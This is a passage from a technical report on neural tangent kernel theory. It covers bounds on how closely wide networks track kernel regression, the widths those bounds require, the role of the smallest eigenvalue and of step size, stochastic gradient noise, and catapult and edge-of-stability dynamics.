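With M = G/n, the first term is the error that the limiting kernel would leave, so the integral is exactly the gap at the training inputs. Along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue s, the contribution of a kernel deviation at time τ shrinks by the factor e^(−s(t−τ)) by time t. Bowman and Montúfar call this damped deviations.

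Suppose H(τ) stays within Δ of G/n in operator norm, and the root-mean-square error starts at 1 or less. Gradient flow never raises that error, so the gap along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s is at most

Δ·(1 − e^(−st))/s,

which is below both Δt and Δ/s. The bound Δt holds without any knowledge of the eigenvalues. The bound Δ/s holds for all time, but it is only useful if s is not tiny compared with Δ.

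Dropping the damping factor gives another bound. The root-mean-square gap over all directions is at most Δ times the accumulated error, which is the integral of the root-mean-square training error over time. If the training error decays quickly, the accumulated error stops growing.

### A positive smallest eigenvalue

If λ0 is positive, the error decays in every direction, and the network can stay close to the kernel predictor forever. The errors decay because the kernel stays near its initial value, and the kernel stays there because the errors decay, so the proof has to establish both together. Du and colleagues introduced this argument for two-layer ReLU networks by counting the neurons that switch on or off. Smooth networks allow a cleaner version, which Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin stated for general models in 2021 and Mosig García and colleagues adapted to two-layer networks with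 both layers trained.

Let J be the matrix whose i-th row is ∇f(xᵢ), and let μ be its smallest singular value at the start, so that μ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix G^m. Suppose J changes by at most ℓ times the distance the weights move, in operator norm. Then the condition is

4ℓ|r(0)| < μ².

The argument takes four steps:

- While the weights are within μ/(2ℓ) of their start, every singular value of J is at least μ/2, because changing a matrix by δ in operator norm moves each singular value by at most δ.
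- The errors obey dr/dt = −JJᵀr/n, so their length falls at least as fast as e^(−μ²t/(4n)).
- The weights move at speed |Jᵀr|/n, while |r| falls at the rate |Jᵀr|²/(n|r|). Since |Jᵀr| is at least (μ/2)|r|, each unit of movement lowers |r| by at least μ/2. The whole path is therefore no longer than 2|r(0)|/μ.
- The condition makes this length smaller than μ/(2ℓ), so the weights never reach the edge of the region where the first step applies.

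For the two-layer network with fixed output signs, smooth activation and symmetric initialisation, ℓ is at most B√(n/m) and |r(0)| is at most √n. If the width is large enough that μ² ≥ 3λ0/4, the condition becomes m > 28.4·B²n²/λ0². With tanh, the width must exceed about 17n²/λ0², which is about 1.7 million neurons for n = 16 and λ0 = 0.05.

The squared movement then never exceeds 16n/(3λ0), which is about 1,700 in the example. This bound is tighter than ηT once the effective training time exceeds about 1,700. Combined with Taylor's theorem, it bounds the linearisation gap at every input for all time. At the smallest width the condition allows, the bound on the gap is exactly 1/2, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 25 times as many neurons, about 43 million.

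The linearisation gap is the easy part. For two fixed kernels whose values differ by at most Δ, the same decay argument bounds the difference between the final predictions at a new input by

Δ·(n/λ0) + (4/3)κΔ·(n/λ0)²,

provided the smallest eigenvalue of G^m is at least 3λ0/4. In the example with κ = 0.5, keeping this below 0.1 requires a kernel error of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The quadratic term has the same source as the factor (ηT)² for finite training.

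Arora and colleagues use this structure in their theorem on fully trained ReLU networks. They first bound how much a change in the kernel can change the final prediction. They then bound the kernel's change at initialisation and its change during training, using the change in each layer's gradient to bound the second. Their bound assumes that the smallest eigenvalue is positive, as does the bound that Lee, Xiao and colleagues proved for all training times.

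Starting from a random output lengthens training. To keep the final gap at most ε, Arora and colleagues multiply the output by a small constant c, which must shrink as a power of ε. This multiplies the kernel by c², so training takes 1/c² times as long. In their experiments with convolutional networks, they set c to 0.05, which makes the kernel 400 times smaller. Lee, Shen and colleagues, who prove the corresponding result for ridge regression, need c of order ελ0/n. For the 16-input example and ε = 0.1, c is 0.0003 and the training time is about 3 × 10⁹, compared with a few thousand for a network that starts at zero.

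### How fast the kernel moves

The exponents in these width requirements depend on how quickly the tangent kernel is allowed to drift. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, study this drift for deep networks with smooth activations and all layers trained under gradient flow. The kernel changes according to

dK⁽²⁾(x, x′)/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ K⁽³⁾(x, x′, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ),

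where K⁽²⁾ is the tangent kernel and K⁽³⁾ is a function of three inputs that measures how the kernel responds to training on xⱼ. K⁽³⁾ in turn changes according to a function K⁽⁴⁾ of four inputs, and so on without end. Huang and Yau call this system the neural tangent hierarchy.

The entries of K⁽ʳ⁾ are provably of order m^(1−r/2), up to logarithms. That would make K⁽³⁾ of order 1/√m, but its leading part is zero at initialisation, leaving a remainder of order 1/m. K⁽³⁾ then grows at a rate set by K⁽⁴⁾, which is also of order 1/m. By time t, the entries of K⁽³⁾ are therefore at most of order (1 + t)/m, and so is the kernel's rate of change.

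Over a time t, an entry of the kernel changes by order (t + t²/2)/m. For m = 10,000 and t = 10, this is 0.006, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 0.049 from the movement bound for the two-layer tanh network. The first estimate is no longer smaller than the movement bound once t is well above m^(1/3).

The faster rate in m reduces the width needed to fit the training data. Training takes a time of about n/λ0, up to logarithms. If the entries of the kernel change by t²/m, the matrix changes by at most n times as much, and this change must stay below λ0, so the width must be about (n/λ0)³. If the entries changed by t/√m instead, the required width would be about (n/λ0)⁴, as in Du and colleagues' result for deep smooth networks. Their λ0 is also the smallest eigenvalue of the last hidden layer's kernel alone. Huang and Yau use the smallest eigenvalue of the whole tangent kernel,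 which sums over layers, and this is typically much larger.

The Jacobian condition gives (n/λ0)² for two layers because it compares the change in J with the smallest singular value √λ0. Comparing the change in the kernel matrix JJᵀ with λ0 would make the result worse by a factor of n/λ0.

| Network | Proof | Sufficient width | n = 16, λ0 = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer ReLU | Du and colleagues | n⁶/λ0⁴ | 3 × 10¹² |
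| Two-layer ReLU | Song and Yang | n⁴/λ0⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| Two-layer ReLU, no factor 1/√m | Munteanu and colleagues | n²/λ0² | 10⁵ |
| Deep, smooth σ | Du and colleagues | n⁴/λ0⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| Deep, smooth σ | Huang and Yau | n³/λ0³ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Two-layer, smooth σ | Jacobian condition | n²/λ0² | 10⁵ |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms. All of these widths guarantee that gradient descent fits the training data, but they don't guarantee that predictions at new inputs come within a given distance of those of kernel regression.

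Some datasets require at least order n neurons, whatever the method. Munteanu and colleagues show this with n points spaced evenly on a circle and labels that alternate in sign. The output must change slope within any three neighbouring points, and each ReLU neuron can add only a few slope changes. The linearised network needs slightly more neurons, order n·log n, because their boundaries stay where the random draw put them. At least one boundary must pass between the points in every group of four neighbours, and it takes about n·log n random draws to hit every group.

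Huang and Yau's estimates also hold only for a limited time. If σ has 2p + 1 bounded derivatives, the limit is m^(p/(2p+2)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. This is m^(1/3) for p = 2 and approaches √m as p grows. The theorem also requires any 2p + 1 training inputs to be linearly independent, so the input dimension must be at least 2p + 1. With ten-dimensional inputs, p is at most 4, so the estimates for a network of width 10,000 hold until time 40 or so.

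Cutting the hierarchy off gives a computable approximation. Holding K⁽ᵖ⁾ at its initial value leaves a finite system of equations, and for p = 2 this system is kernel gradient flow with the initial kernel K^m. Huang and Yau bound its root-mean-square distance from the network, on the training inputs, by a quantity of order

(1 + t)·t^(p−1)·min(t, n/λ0)/m^(p/2),

for even p and for times up to order √(λ0m/n). At width 10,000 and t = 5, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.015 for p = 2 and 0.00004 for p = 4. The second system is expensive, since K⁽⁴⁾ has n⁴ entries, or 10¹² for a thousand inputs.

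The case p = 2 matters most for the comparison with kernels, because the network is then within order 1/m of kernel gradient flow on K^m at any fixed time. K^m differs from the limiting kernel K by order 1/√m, so in a very wide network most of the gap to kernel gradient flow on K comes from the random draw of neurons.

### Why the smallest eigenvalue shrinks, and what the labels change

Bounds that contain n/λ0 get worse with more data because n grows and λ0, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, can fall. Adding an input never raises λ0, because the old kernel matrix is a diagonal block of the new one, and the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never larger than that of any of its diagonal blocks.

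λ0 is at most the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix for any pair of inputs. For the two-layer ReLU kernel, that eigenvalue is about φ/(2π) when the angle φ between the two inputs is small. Among a thousand random points on the unit sphere in three dimensions, the closest pair is typically about 0.003 radians apart, so λ0 is at most about 0.00045. Then n/λ0 is above two million, and even the mildest requirement in the table, n²/λ0², is at least about 5 × 10¹² neurons.

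The bounds are so pessimistic because they allow the labels to point entirely along the eigenvector on which training is slowest. Real labels do not seem to do that. In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) computed tangent kernel matrices for a five-layer convolutional network and a five-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 images, in batches of 100. Apart from the top few directions, the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of the eigenvalue. The squared component of the initial error f₀ − y, which includes the random initial output, was roughly proportional to the eigenvalue itself. Both patterns persisted during training.

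Two inputs at a small angle φ illustrate the reason. The slow eigenvector is the difference direction, (1, −1)/√2, and its eigenvalue is of order φ. The labels' squared component along this eigenvector is (y₁ − y₂)²/2, which is of order φ² if similar inputs have similar labels. Marreddy and Liu extend the argument to larger datasets that contain a close pair, but only for the eigenvector the pair produces. Only the measurements support the pattern across the rest of the spectrum.

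Given the alignment of the initial error, the loss of a sufficiently wide network provably follows the trace of (I − ηG/n)^(2T)·G/n, up to a constant factor and a small additive error (here converted to the averaged loss). On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this formula tracked the measured training curve of the convolutional network, while the bound based on the smallest eigenvalue stayed almost flat. If the i-th eigenvalue of G/n falls as i^(−q), the time to reach a loss ε is of order ε^(−q/(q−1)) or n^q, whichever is smaller, times a logarithm. For q = 2, ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 1,000,000.

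However, the theorem does not reduce the required width, which still contains 1/λ0 to the power 6L + 4 for L hidden layers, or the tenth power for a single hidden layer. Alignment explains why training is fast, but the proof still relies on the smallest eigenvalue to show that the network stays close to its linearisation.

Alignment also affects the gap, because it changes how fast the error accumulates. One example is the gap between kernel gradient flow on K^m and on K with q = 2. From a zero start, with the alignment measured for labels, the root-mean-square error falls as t^(−3/4), so the accumulated error grows only as t^(1/4). At time 10,000 the bound on the gap at the training inputs is about 10Δ, up to a constant, instead of 10,000Δ. From a random start, the initial error is more weakly aligned, so the accumulated error grows as t^(3/4) and the bound is about 1,000Δ. Symmetric initialisation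 therefore helps even after the initial output has faded from the training inputs.

### Stopping early and following the fast directions

Bounds in powers of ηT do not depend on the smallest eigenvalue, so they are the natural choice if training stops early. The damped-deviations identity suggests that they can be refined by requiring accuracy only in directions with eigenvalues well above 1/t, because by time t those directions have been fitted and their deviations have faded.

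Bowman and Montúfar do this on the whole input distribution instead of the training set. They use the operator that maps a function g to the average of K(x, X)g(X) over random inputs X. Its eigenfunctions replace the eigenvectors of G/n. The eigenvalues of G/n converge to the operator's eigenvalues as the sample grows, so s can stand for both. For inputs spread evenly over a circle, the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines.

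The setting is a two-layer network with biases and a smooth activation, with all weights trained by gradient flow on noiseless labels from a fixed function. The network learns the component of that function along each leading eigenfunction at a rate close to its eigenvalue. To bring the error along the top k eigenfunctions below ε, the theorem requires a width of order s_k^(−4)·ε^(−2), up to logarithms. For ε = 0.1, this is on the order of a million neurons when s_k = 0.1 and 10¹⁰ when s_k = 0.01.

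Setting ηT = 1/s_k in the bound (ηT)⁴/m and requiring a squared error of ε² gives the same width. This suggests that the fourth power comes from following a direction until the network has learned it. Earlier work by Cao and colleagues needed a width of at least order s_k^(−14) or ε^(−6), whichever is larger. In the first example, that is 10¹⁴. They studied ReLU networks under gradient descent and tracked the error only on the training data, so the two widths are not strictly comparable.

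The requirement depends on the slowest direction being followed, not on λ0, so the theorem still applies when there are more training examples than weights. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Bowman, 2023), a doctoral thesis, gives a later version for deep networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. This version compares a finite network trained on n samples with an infinitely wide one trained on the whole distribution. The difference between them vanishes up to any finite stopping time, even if the width grows only in proportion to n.

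The thesis also proves that only a bounded number of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues are of the same order as the largest, and that the rest of the spectrum gets much of its shape from the inputs' inner products. Training is therefore fast in only a few directions, and a short run follows the kernel predictor closely in those directions and makes little progress in the others.

The same identity also gives a result on training errors in wide networks that needs less width than earlier work. In a separate 2019 paper, Arora and colleagues showed that the error along each eigenvector decays at a rate set by its eigenvalue if the width is at least of order n⁷. Bowman and Montúfar prove the analogous statement with a width smaller by a factor of n²/(dδ⁴), where δ is the allowed failure probability. For a thousand inputs in ten dimensions, n²/d alone is 100,000. The networks differ here too, since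 Arora and colleagues trained only the hidden layer of a ReLU network.

### A penalty that holds the weights near their start

A penalty can replace the stopping time. Add (λ/2)|θ − θ(0)|² to the loss of the two-layer smooth network with symmetric initialisation. The total starts at 1/2 or less, and gradient descent with a small enough step size never raises it. So at every step

|θ − θ(0)|² ≤ 1/λ,

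however long training runs. The linearisation gap is at most B/(2λ√m) for the same reason, which is the earlier bound with 1/λ in place of ηT.

The penalty also damps the drift. Compare the network's weights with those of the linearised network trained on the penalised loss. Each step adds an error of length at most ηE, where

E = (B/√m)(1/√λ + A/(2λ)),

and each step also multiplies the accumulated difference by at most 1 − ηλ. The difference can therefore never exceed E/λ. The linearised network is an ordinary ridge regression problem, so it converges to the kernel ridge predictor with the initial kernel, and its distance from that solution shrinks by 1 − ηλ per step. After J steps, at every input x of length one,

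|f_J(x) − k(x)·(G^m + nλI)⁻¹y| ≤ B/(2λ√m) + AE/λ + A(1 − ηλ)^J/√λ,

where k(x) is built from the initial kernel too.

For tanh with m = 10,000 and λ = 0.04 (an effective training time of 25), the linearisation part is still 0.096, but the drift part is 3.4. Reducing the drift part to 0.1 takes about 11 million neurons. The last part drops below 0.01 after about 310 steps of size 0.5. For small λ the whole bound is of order 1/(λ²√m), so with 1/λ as the training time, the squared bound again grows as the fourth power of time.

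Nothing in this argument uses λ0, but as with early stopping, the slow directions stay unfitted.

Zhou, Li and Gu (2020) use a penalty of this kind in NeuralUCB, an algorithm for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and observes only the reward of the one it chose. NeuralUCB fits a deep ReLU network to the past rewards with J steps of gradient descent. Their bound on the gap between the trained weights and the ridge regression solution for the initial gradient features again has two parts, one that shrinks geometrically in J and one that shrinks as the width grows.

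Ordinary weight decay instead penalises |θ|², which pulls the weights towards zero and moves them much further. In ten dimensions, the starting weight vector of a network with 10,000 hidden neurons has length about 316. With λ = 0.04, weight decay alone would move the weights a distance of 200 by time 25, while the penalty towards the start keeps them within 5 of their starting values.

Lee, Shen and colleagues prove their ridge equivalence for this ordinary penalty. The penalty is manageable in a two-layer ReLU network because the output scales in proportion to the hidden weights. In a deeper network with several trained layers, the output scales as a higher power of the weights, so the penalty must be divided by the number of trained layers to have the same effect. In their proof, the distance between the network's training predictions and the ridge solution decays at a rate set by the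 tangent kernel matrix plus the penalty, while a term proportional to the kernel deviation increases that distance.

### When the average includes unlucky starts

All the guarantees so far hold with high probability over the random initialisation, which leaves the remaining cases unconstrained. A Wasserstein distance between distributions averages over every initialisation and cannot ignore them. The bound of Mosig García and colleagues, for two-layer networks with bounded, smooth activations and both layers trained, contains a term for the unlucky starts. On the averaged loss, the squared quadratic distance between the network's output at a test input and the Gaussian process is at most

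r·[a₁·log m/(λ0³·m·d) + a₂·d·(1 + (t/n)⁸)/(λ0^r·m^(r/4))],

where a₁ and a₂ do not depend on m, d or t, and r is any number of at least 5 for which the width satisfies a version of the Jacobian condition.

The first term comes from ordinary initializations and does not depend on time because λ0 > 0. The second comes from initializations where the initial kernel matrix may be nearly singular. Nothing damps the errors there, as in the one-example case with a cancelled eigenvalue, so the estimates grow with t. These initializations are rare enough that the average stays small, provided training does not run too long for the given width.

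A larger r allows a longer training time, so the bound can hold for times that grow polynomially with the width. But raising r by one divides the second term by λ0·m^(1/4), which shrinks the term only if the width m is above 1/λ0⁴, or 160,000 neurons for λ0 = 0.05.

The proof also contains a time-dependent error term that the theorem's final formula omits. It compares the network with its linearisation and then the linearisation with the Gaussian process, and the second comparison has an error of order (1 + (t/n)²)/m at test inputs. Taken at face value, this error exceeds the (log m)/m rate once t/n is above about √(log m), and it makes the bound useless when t/n reaches √m. A more careful argument could probably remove the growth with time, because the theorem assumes λ0 > 0, which makes the errors at the training inputs decay.

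Mosig García and colleagues leave open whether the eighth power is sharp. They suggest it may mark the edge of the kernel regime, where networks with unlucky initialisations or very long training begin to change their features. The (log m)/m rate may not be the best possible either, since the squared distance at initialisation is known to fall as 1/m².

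## Step size and stochastic gradients

The bounds so far assume that every step uses the whole dataset and that the step size is small enough for stable training. Computing each step from a random subset of the data adds a gap that extra width does not close, and a step size above the stability limit can take a network of any width out of the kernel regime.

### The stability limit

Kernel gradient descent multiplies the training error along an eigenvector of G/n by 1 − ηs at each step, where s is the eigenvalue. If ηs is below 1, the error shrinks and keeps its sign. If ηs is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots, so the error changes sign but still shrinks. If ηs is above 2, the error changes sign and grows. Training therefore diverges when η exceeds 2/s₁, where s₁ is the largest eigenvalue of G/n, unless the labels have no component along the top eigenvector.

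For the two ReLU inputs 60 degrees apart, the eigenvalues of G/n are 1/3 and 1/6, so the step size limit is η = 6. With equal labels, a step size of 3 fits both examples in a single step. A step size of 6.6 multiplies the error by −1.2 at each step, so after 20 steps it is 38 times its initial size. Under the plain-sum loss, the limit is n times smaller.

When the step size η is below 1/s₁, it matters almost only through the product ηT. The fraction of the error left after T steps differs from its gradient-flow value by at most about 0.27/T in any direction. For ηT = 25 and η = 0.5, the largest difference is 0.005, and halving the step size at fixed ηT halves it. The coupling bounds also depend on ηT, because each of the T steps contributes an error proportional to η. In these bounds, η appears on its own only in the condition that keeps the steps stable.

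Kernel gradient descent still converges when the step size η is between 1/s₁ and 2/s₁, but the coupling argument can give a weaker bound on the drift gap. The sharper sum for this gap relies on errors in directions with large eigenvalues fading quickly. If a direction has eigenvalue s and ηs is close to 2, the error in that direction changes sign at every step and hardly shrinks, so the bound can grow by a factor of up to √T. This is one reason proofs usually keep the step size below 1/s₁.

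### The step sizes that proofs allow

The earliest finite-width proofs needed much smaller steps than the stability limit. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, first proved convergence for gradient flow and then extended it to steps of order λ0/n² on the plain-sum loss, which is λ0/n on the averaged loss. The reason is visible in one step with a fixed kernel whose values are at most 1. If r is the vector of errors, then

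|r′|² = |r|² − 2η r·(G/n)r + η²|(G/n)r|².

A proof can bound the second term using the smallest eigenvalue and the third using the largest possible one, which gives |r′|² ≤ |r|²(1 − 2ηλ0/n + η²). This bound guarantees that the error shrinks only when η is below 2λ0/n. That limit is stricter than necessary, because no single direction has both the smallest and the largest eigenvalue. Treating the directions separately recovers the condition ηs < 2.

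With 16 inputs and λ0 = 0.05, a step size of λ0/n is about 0.003, and reducing the slowest component of the error by a factor of e takes about 100,000 steps. With a step size of 2, which is stable for the two-layer ReLU kernel on unit-length inputs, the same reduction takes about 160 steps.

Lee and colleagues allow any step size below a critical value, which for the averaged loss is 2/(s₁ + sₙ), where s₁ and sₙ = λ0/n are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of G/n. Up to this value, the error shrinks most slowly in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, so each step multiplies the total error by at most 1 − ηsₙ. Above it, the direction with the largest eigenvalue becomes the slowest because the steps overshoot there. For the two ReLU inputs, the critical step size is 4, and at that size each step shrinks both components of the error by a factor of 3.

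Zhou and colleagues limit the step size to C^(−L), which does not depend on n, λ0, the width or the number of steps, but can be well below the stability limit. In the two-layer tanh example, the corresponding condition allowed step sizes up to 0.98, while the kernel's stability limit is at least 4.3.

| Result | Largest step, averaged loss | Training time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, two-layer ReLU | order λ0/n | unlimited |
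| Lee and colleagues, deep | 2/(s₁ + sₙ) | unlimited |
| Zhou and colleagues, deep, bounded smooth σ | C^(−L) | ηT up to n/(C^L·log(n/δ)) |

### Reusing a step size at another width

If wide networks train like a kernel method, the best step size should hardly depend on width, so one could find it with a small network and reuse it for a large one. In *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) study when this works if the number of steps grows with the width. Their network multiplies the input by three matrices. The first and last stay at their random starting values, and only the middle one is trained, by full-batch gradient descent on the averaged squared loss.

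The output is linear in the trained matrix, so the tangent kernel never moves and the linearisation and drift gaps are exactly zero at any width. What remains is the sampling gap. The loss after T steps is exactly

(1/2n) r₀·(I − ηG^m/n)^(2T) r₀,

where r₀ is the vector of initial errors. As the width grows, G^m approaches the matrix of inner products of the inputs divided by their dimension.

At infinite width, the best step size for long training approaches 2/(s₁ + s_r), where s₁ and s_r are the largest and smallest positive eigenvalues of the limiting G/n. This is below the stability limit 2/s₁ and equals Lee and colleagues' critical step if G is invertible. At this step size, the residuals along the eigenvectors for s₁ and s_r shrink by the same factor, q = (s₁ − s_r)/(s₁ + s_r), at each step.

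Sakai and Imaizumi call the transfer fast if, at the same T, reusing a small network's step size at infinite width adds negligible loss compared with the difference between the best losses at the two widths. They prove that transfer is fast for a fixed dataset when T grows without limit but more slowly than √m. They assume that the labels have components along both extreme eigenvectors and that neither extreme eigenvalue is repeated.

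The square root comes from the random draw of neurons, which shifts the kernel matrix by order 1/√m. That shift moves the best step size by order 1/√m and changes each factor 1 − ηs. Over T steps, these changes compound to a relative change in the loss of order T/(q√m). Using a slightly wrong step size raises the loss by only the square of this relative change, because the loss as a function of step size is flat around its minimum. The ratio of this increase to the difference in loss between widths is therefore of order T/(q√m), which vanishes when T grows more slowly than √m.

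Suppose s₁ = 0.5 and s_r = 0.05. The best step size tends to 3.64, the stability limit is 4, and q is 0.82. At width 10,000, the ratio is about 0.12 after 10 steps and 1.2 after 100, ignoring constants. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for this spectrum, and Sakai and Imaizumi expect different rates for other spectra.

The best step size can converge as width grows without guaranteeing fast transfer. If all eigenvalues are equal, for example, an infinitely wide network can fit the data in one step. At finite width m, the best step size is still within order 1/√m of its limit. But the difference between the best losses and the extra loss from reusing a step size are both tiny, of order m^(−T), so neither is negligible compared with the other.

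### Gradients from one random example

At each step, stochastic gradient descent uses the gradient at one example, drawn uniformly at random, instead of the average gradient over the dataset. Theorem 4 of Zhou and colleagues compares a network trained this way with full-batch kernel gradient descent on the limiting kernel. Its assumptions on the data, activation, initialisation and effective training time are the same as in their full-batch theorem, but the step size must be at most 1/(C^L(log T + 1)) and the width must be at least of order C^L·d(ηT)⁵·log²(m/δ).

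With high probability over the initialisation and the training sample, the squared gap, averaged over the random choice of examples, is then at most of order

C^L·[d(ηT)⁵·log²(m)/m + η·log T].

The proof compares four pairs of predictors instead of three:

| Comparison | Squared gap, up to C^L and logarithms in m |
|---|---|
| Network and its linearisation | (ηT)³/m |
| Linearisation and kernel stochastic gradient descent, both with K^m | (ηT)⁵/m |
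| Kernel stochastic gradient descent and kernel gradient descent, both with K^m | η·log T |
| Kernel gradient descent with K^m and with K | d(ηT)⁴/m |

The weights still move a squared distance of at most 4ηk in k steps, whichever examples the algorithm draws. However, a step that lowers the error on one example can raise it on others, so the loss may go up. The proof can therefore no longer bound the mean absolute error by 1, as the full-batch proof does. It can only bound the error using the distance the weights move, and this bound is of order C^L·√(ηk) at any input. As a result, the induction that controls the weights needs a width of order (ηT)⁴ instead of (ηT)³.

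The extra power of ηT in the gap comes instead from how the errors accumulate. Each step still adds an error of order η(ηT)^(3/2)/√m to the linearised dynamics. With full batches, every later step applies the same operator I − ηS to that error and damps it predictably. With random examples, the operator changes at each step, and Zhou and colleagues use only the fact that none of these operators increases a function's norm. Adding up the T errors without damping gives (ηT)^(5/2)/√m, and squaring this gives the fifth power of ηT.

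### Why the sampling noise averages out

The comparison between kernel stochastic gradient descent and kernel gradient descent depends on the neural network only through the kernel K^m. Zhou and colleagues take the bound from Lin and Rosasco's earlier work on kernel methods, and a short calculation shows how it arises.

A step on one random example equals the full-batch step plus ηξₖ, where the noise ξₖ has mean zero given all earlier draws. Unrolling the recursion gives the difference between the two predictors after T steps:

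η Σ_q (I − ηS)^q ξ_(T−1−q), with q running from 0 to T − 1.

When one squares this sum and takes the average, the products of noise from different steps vanish. Only the T squared terms remain. Let κ bound the kernel and let M bound the expected mean squared training error. The expected squared norm of each ξₖ is then at most κM. The inequality √s(1 − ηs)^q ≤ 1/√(η(1 + 2q)), which bounded the drift gap, now limits the expected squared difference on the training inputs to

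η² Σ_q κM/(η(1 + 2q)) ≤ ηκM(1 + log T).

Because the stochastic gradient errors are random, smaller steps average over more draws in the same effective training time ηT. If the errors all pointed the same way, their total would depend on ηT and would not shrink with the step size. The damping of old noise leaves a logarithm of T instead of a factor ηT.

The step-size condition keeps M from growing too large. Noise raises the training error, and a larger training error makes the next steps noisier. If η·log T is small enough, this feedback cannot build up.

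More width does not reduce the noise, because the noise comes from drawing examples, not neurons. An infinitely wide network trained on random examples follows kernel stochastic gradient descent with K and essentially the same η, κ and M. Smaller steps reduce the noise. Larger batches do too, because averaging the gradient over b independent draws divides the expected squared noise by b.

With ηT = 25 in ten dimensions and the unspecified constants set to one, reducing η·log T to 0.01 requires a step size of about 0.001 and 25,000 steps. Reducing the width term to 0.01 requires about 9 trillion neurons per layer, compared with 270 billion for full-batch training. The 25,000 steps compute 25,000 gradients of the network, half as many as 50 full-batch steps of size 0.5 on a thousand examples.

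The noise term is also pessimistic for training to convergence, though reasonable for early stopping, because the bound replaces the shrinking training errors with a constant. The noise is proportional to these errors, so it vanishes if the algorithm fits every label. Kernel stochastic gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the functions K^m(xᵢ, ·), and when λ0 is positive for K^m, exactly one combination of them fits all the labels. Both algorithms therefore end at the same predictor if both fit the data.

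### Above the limit: the catapult

A linear model diverges when the step size exceeds the stability limit, but a network can still converge because its curvature can change during training. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz et al., 2020) describes three phases. In the lazy phase, the linearised model is stable. In the catapult phase, it diverges but the network converges. In the divergent phase, neither converges.

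Their model is small enough to follow by hand. Take a two-layer linear network f = u·v/√m with a single input of 1 and a label of 0, and train both weight vectors. The tangent kernel at the input is the number κ = (|u|² + |v|²)/m. One step of gradient descent gives

f′ = f(1 − ηκ + η²f²/m),

κ′ = κ + (ηf²/m)(ηκ − 4).

As long as f² is much smaller than m, the terms with 1/m are negligible. The kernel then stays constant and each step multiplies f by 1 − ηκ, as in kernel gradient descent. If ηκ lies between 2 and 4, the output grows until f² is comparable to m. κ then falls, because ηκ − 4 in the second equation is negative. Once ηκ is below 2, the output shrinks again and training converges. If ηκ starts above 4, the kernel and the output grow together, and training diverges.

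For m = 10,000, κ = 2, f = 1 and η = 1.5, the output roughly doubles in size for the first few steps. By step 7 it is about 57, and the loss has risen from 0.5 to about 1,600. κ falls to 0.26 at the next step and settles near 0.15 as the output goes to zero. Kernel gradient descent with the initial kernel would give an output of about a million in size after 20 steps.

Width delays this but does not prevent it. A network a hundred times as wide needs about three more doubling steps before its kernel changes, and the final change is just as large. For any fixed number of steps, a wide enough network still follows the kernel predictor, since both are diverging. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore let width and training time grow together, a case that a theorem over a fixed time interval does not cover.

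In this model the largest stable step is 4 divided by the initial curvature. For ReLU networks, Lewkowycz and colleagues conjectured a value of about 12 divided by the initial curvature, and their experiments agreed in many cases. A step between 2 divided by the initial curvature and the largest stable step takes the network to a flatter region, where the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian (the sharpness) is lower than at the start.

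### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues observed in 2021 that, in networks of ordinary width, full-batch gradient descent tends to increase the sharpness until it reaches the stability limit of 2/η, and the sharpness then fluctuates around that value. This is called the edge of stability. Under squared loss, the sharpness is close to the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix divided by n. In the kernel regime that eigenvalue hardly changes, so a step size that is stable at the start remains stable.

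The eigenvectors of the kernel change too. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability*, measured the kernel-target alignment,

y·Gy / (|y|²‖G‖),

where ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the tangent kernel matrix. The alignment is high when the kernel's leading eigenvectors point along the labels, which are the directions kernel gradient descent fits fastest.

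They trained a four-layer GeLU network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, with squared loss and labels of ±1. All runs started from the same weights and continued to about the same training loss, so the step size was the main difference between them. Larger steps led to higher final alignment, both in this network and in a small vision transformer.

The alignment rose fastest while the sharpness was falling. In one run of the GeLU network, the sharpness fell between steps 96 and 102, and the alignment rose by 0.029. Over the next 15 steps, the sharpness rose and the alignment dropped by 0.021. In the transformer, each period of falling sharpness raised the alignment, and each later period of rising sharpness lowered it slightly.

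For a two-layer linear network, Jiang and colleagues assume that the first weight matrix has rank one early in training. Let X hold the inputs as columns. The outputs on the training set are then cv, where c is a number and v a vector, and the tangent kernel matrix is

G = c²XᵀX + vvᵀ.

Suppose the first term dominates the largest eigenvalue. Lowering the sharpness then means lowering c, and the outputs can stay near the labels only if v grows to about y/c. The second term is then close to yyᵀ/c², so it points along the labels and gains weight relative to the first. Oscillation at the edge of stability therefore changes the kernel in a direction that helps fit the target, which no predictor with a fixed kernel can do.

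### Large steps under cross-entropy loss

The stability results above all concern squared loss, for which the limit on the step size is strict at large width. Practitioners usually train classifiers and language models with cross-entropy loss, which compares the label with probabilities computed from the outputs. They also usually omit the factors 1/√m and draw smaller starting weights instead. Lee and colleagues note that the equivalent step size in this usual scaling is smaller by a factor of the width, so a constant step in this report corresponds to a step of order 1/m there.

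The theory predicts instability for step sizes that shrink more slowly than 1/m, but in practice the best step sizes often shrink only about as fast as 1/√m. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, traced most of this discrepancy to the loss function.

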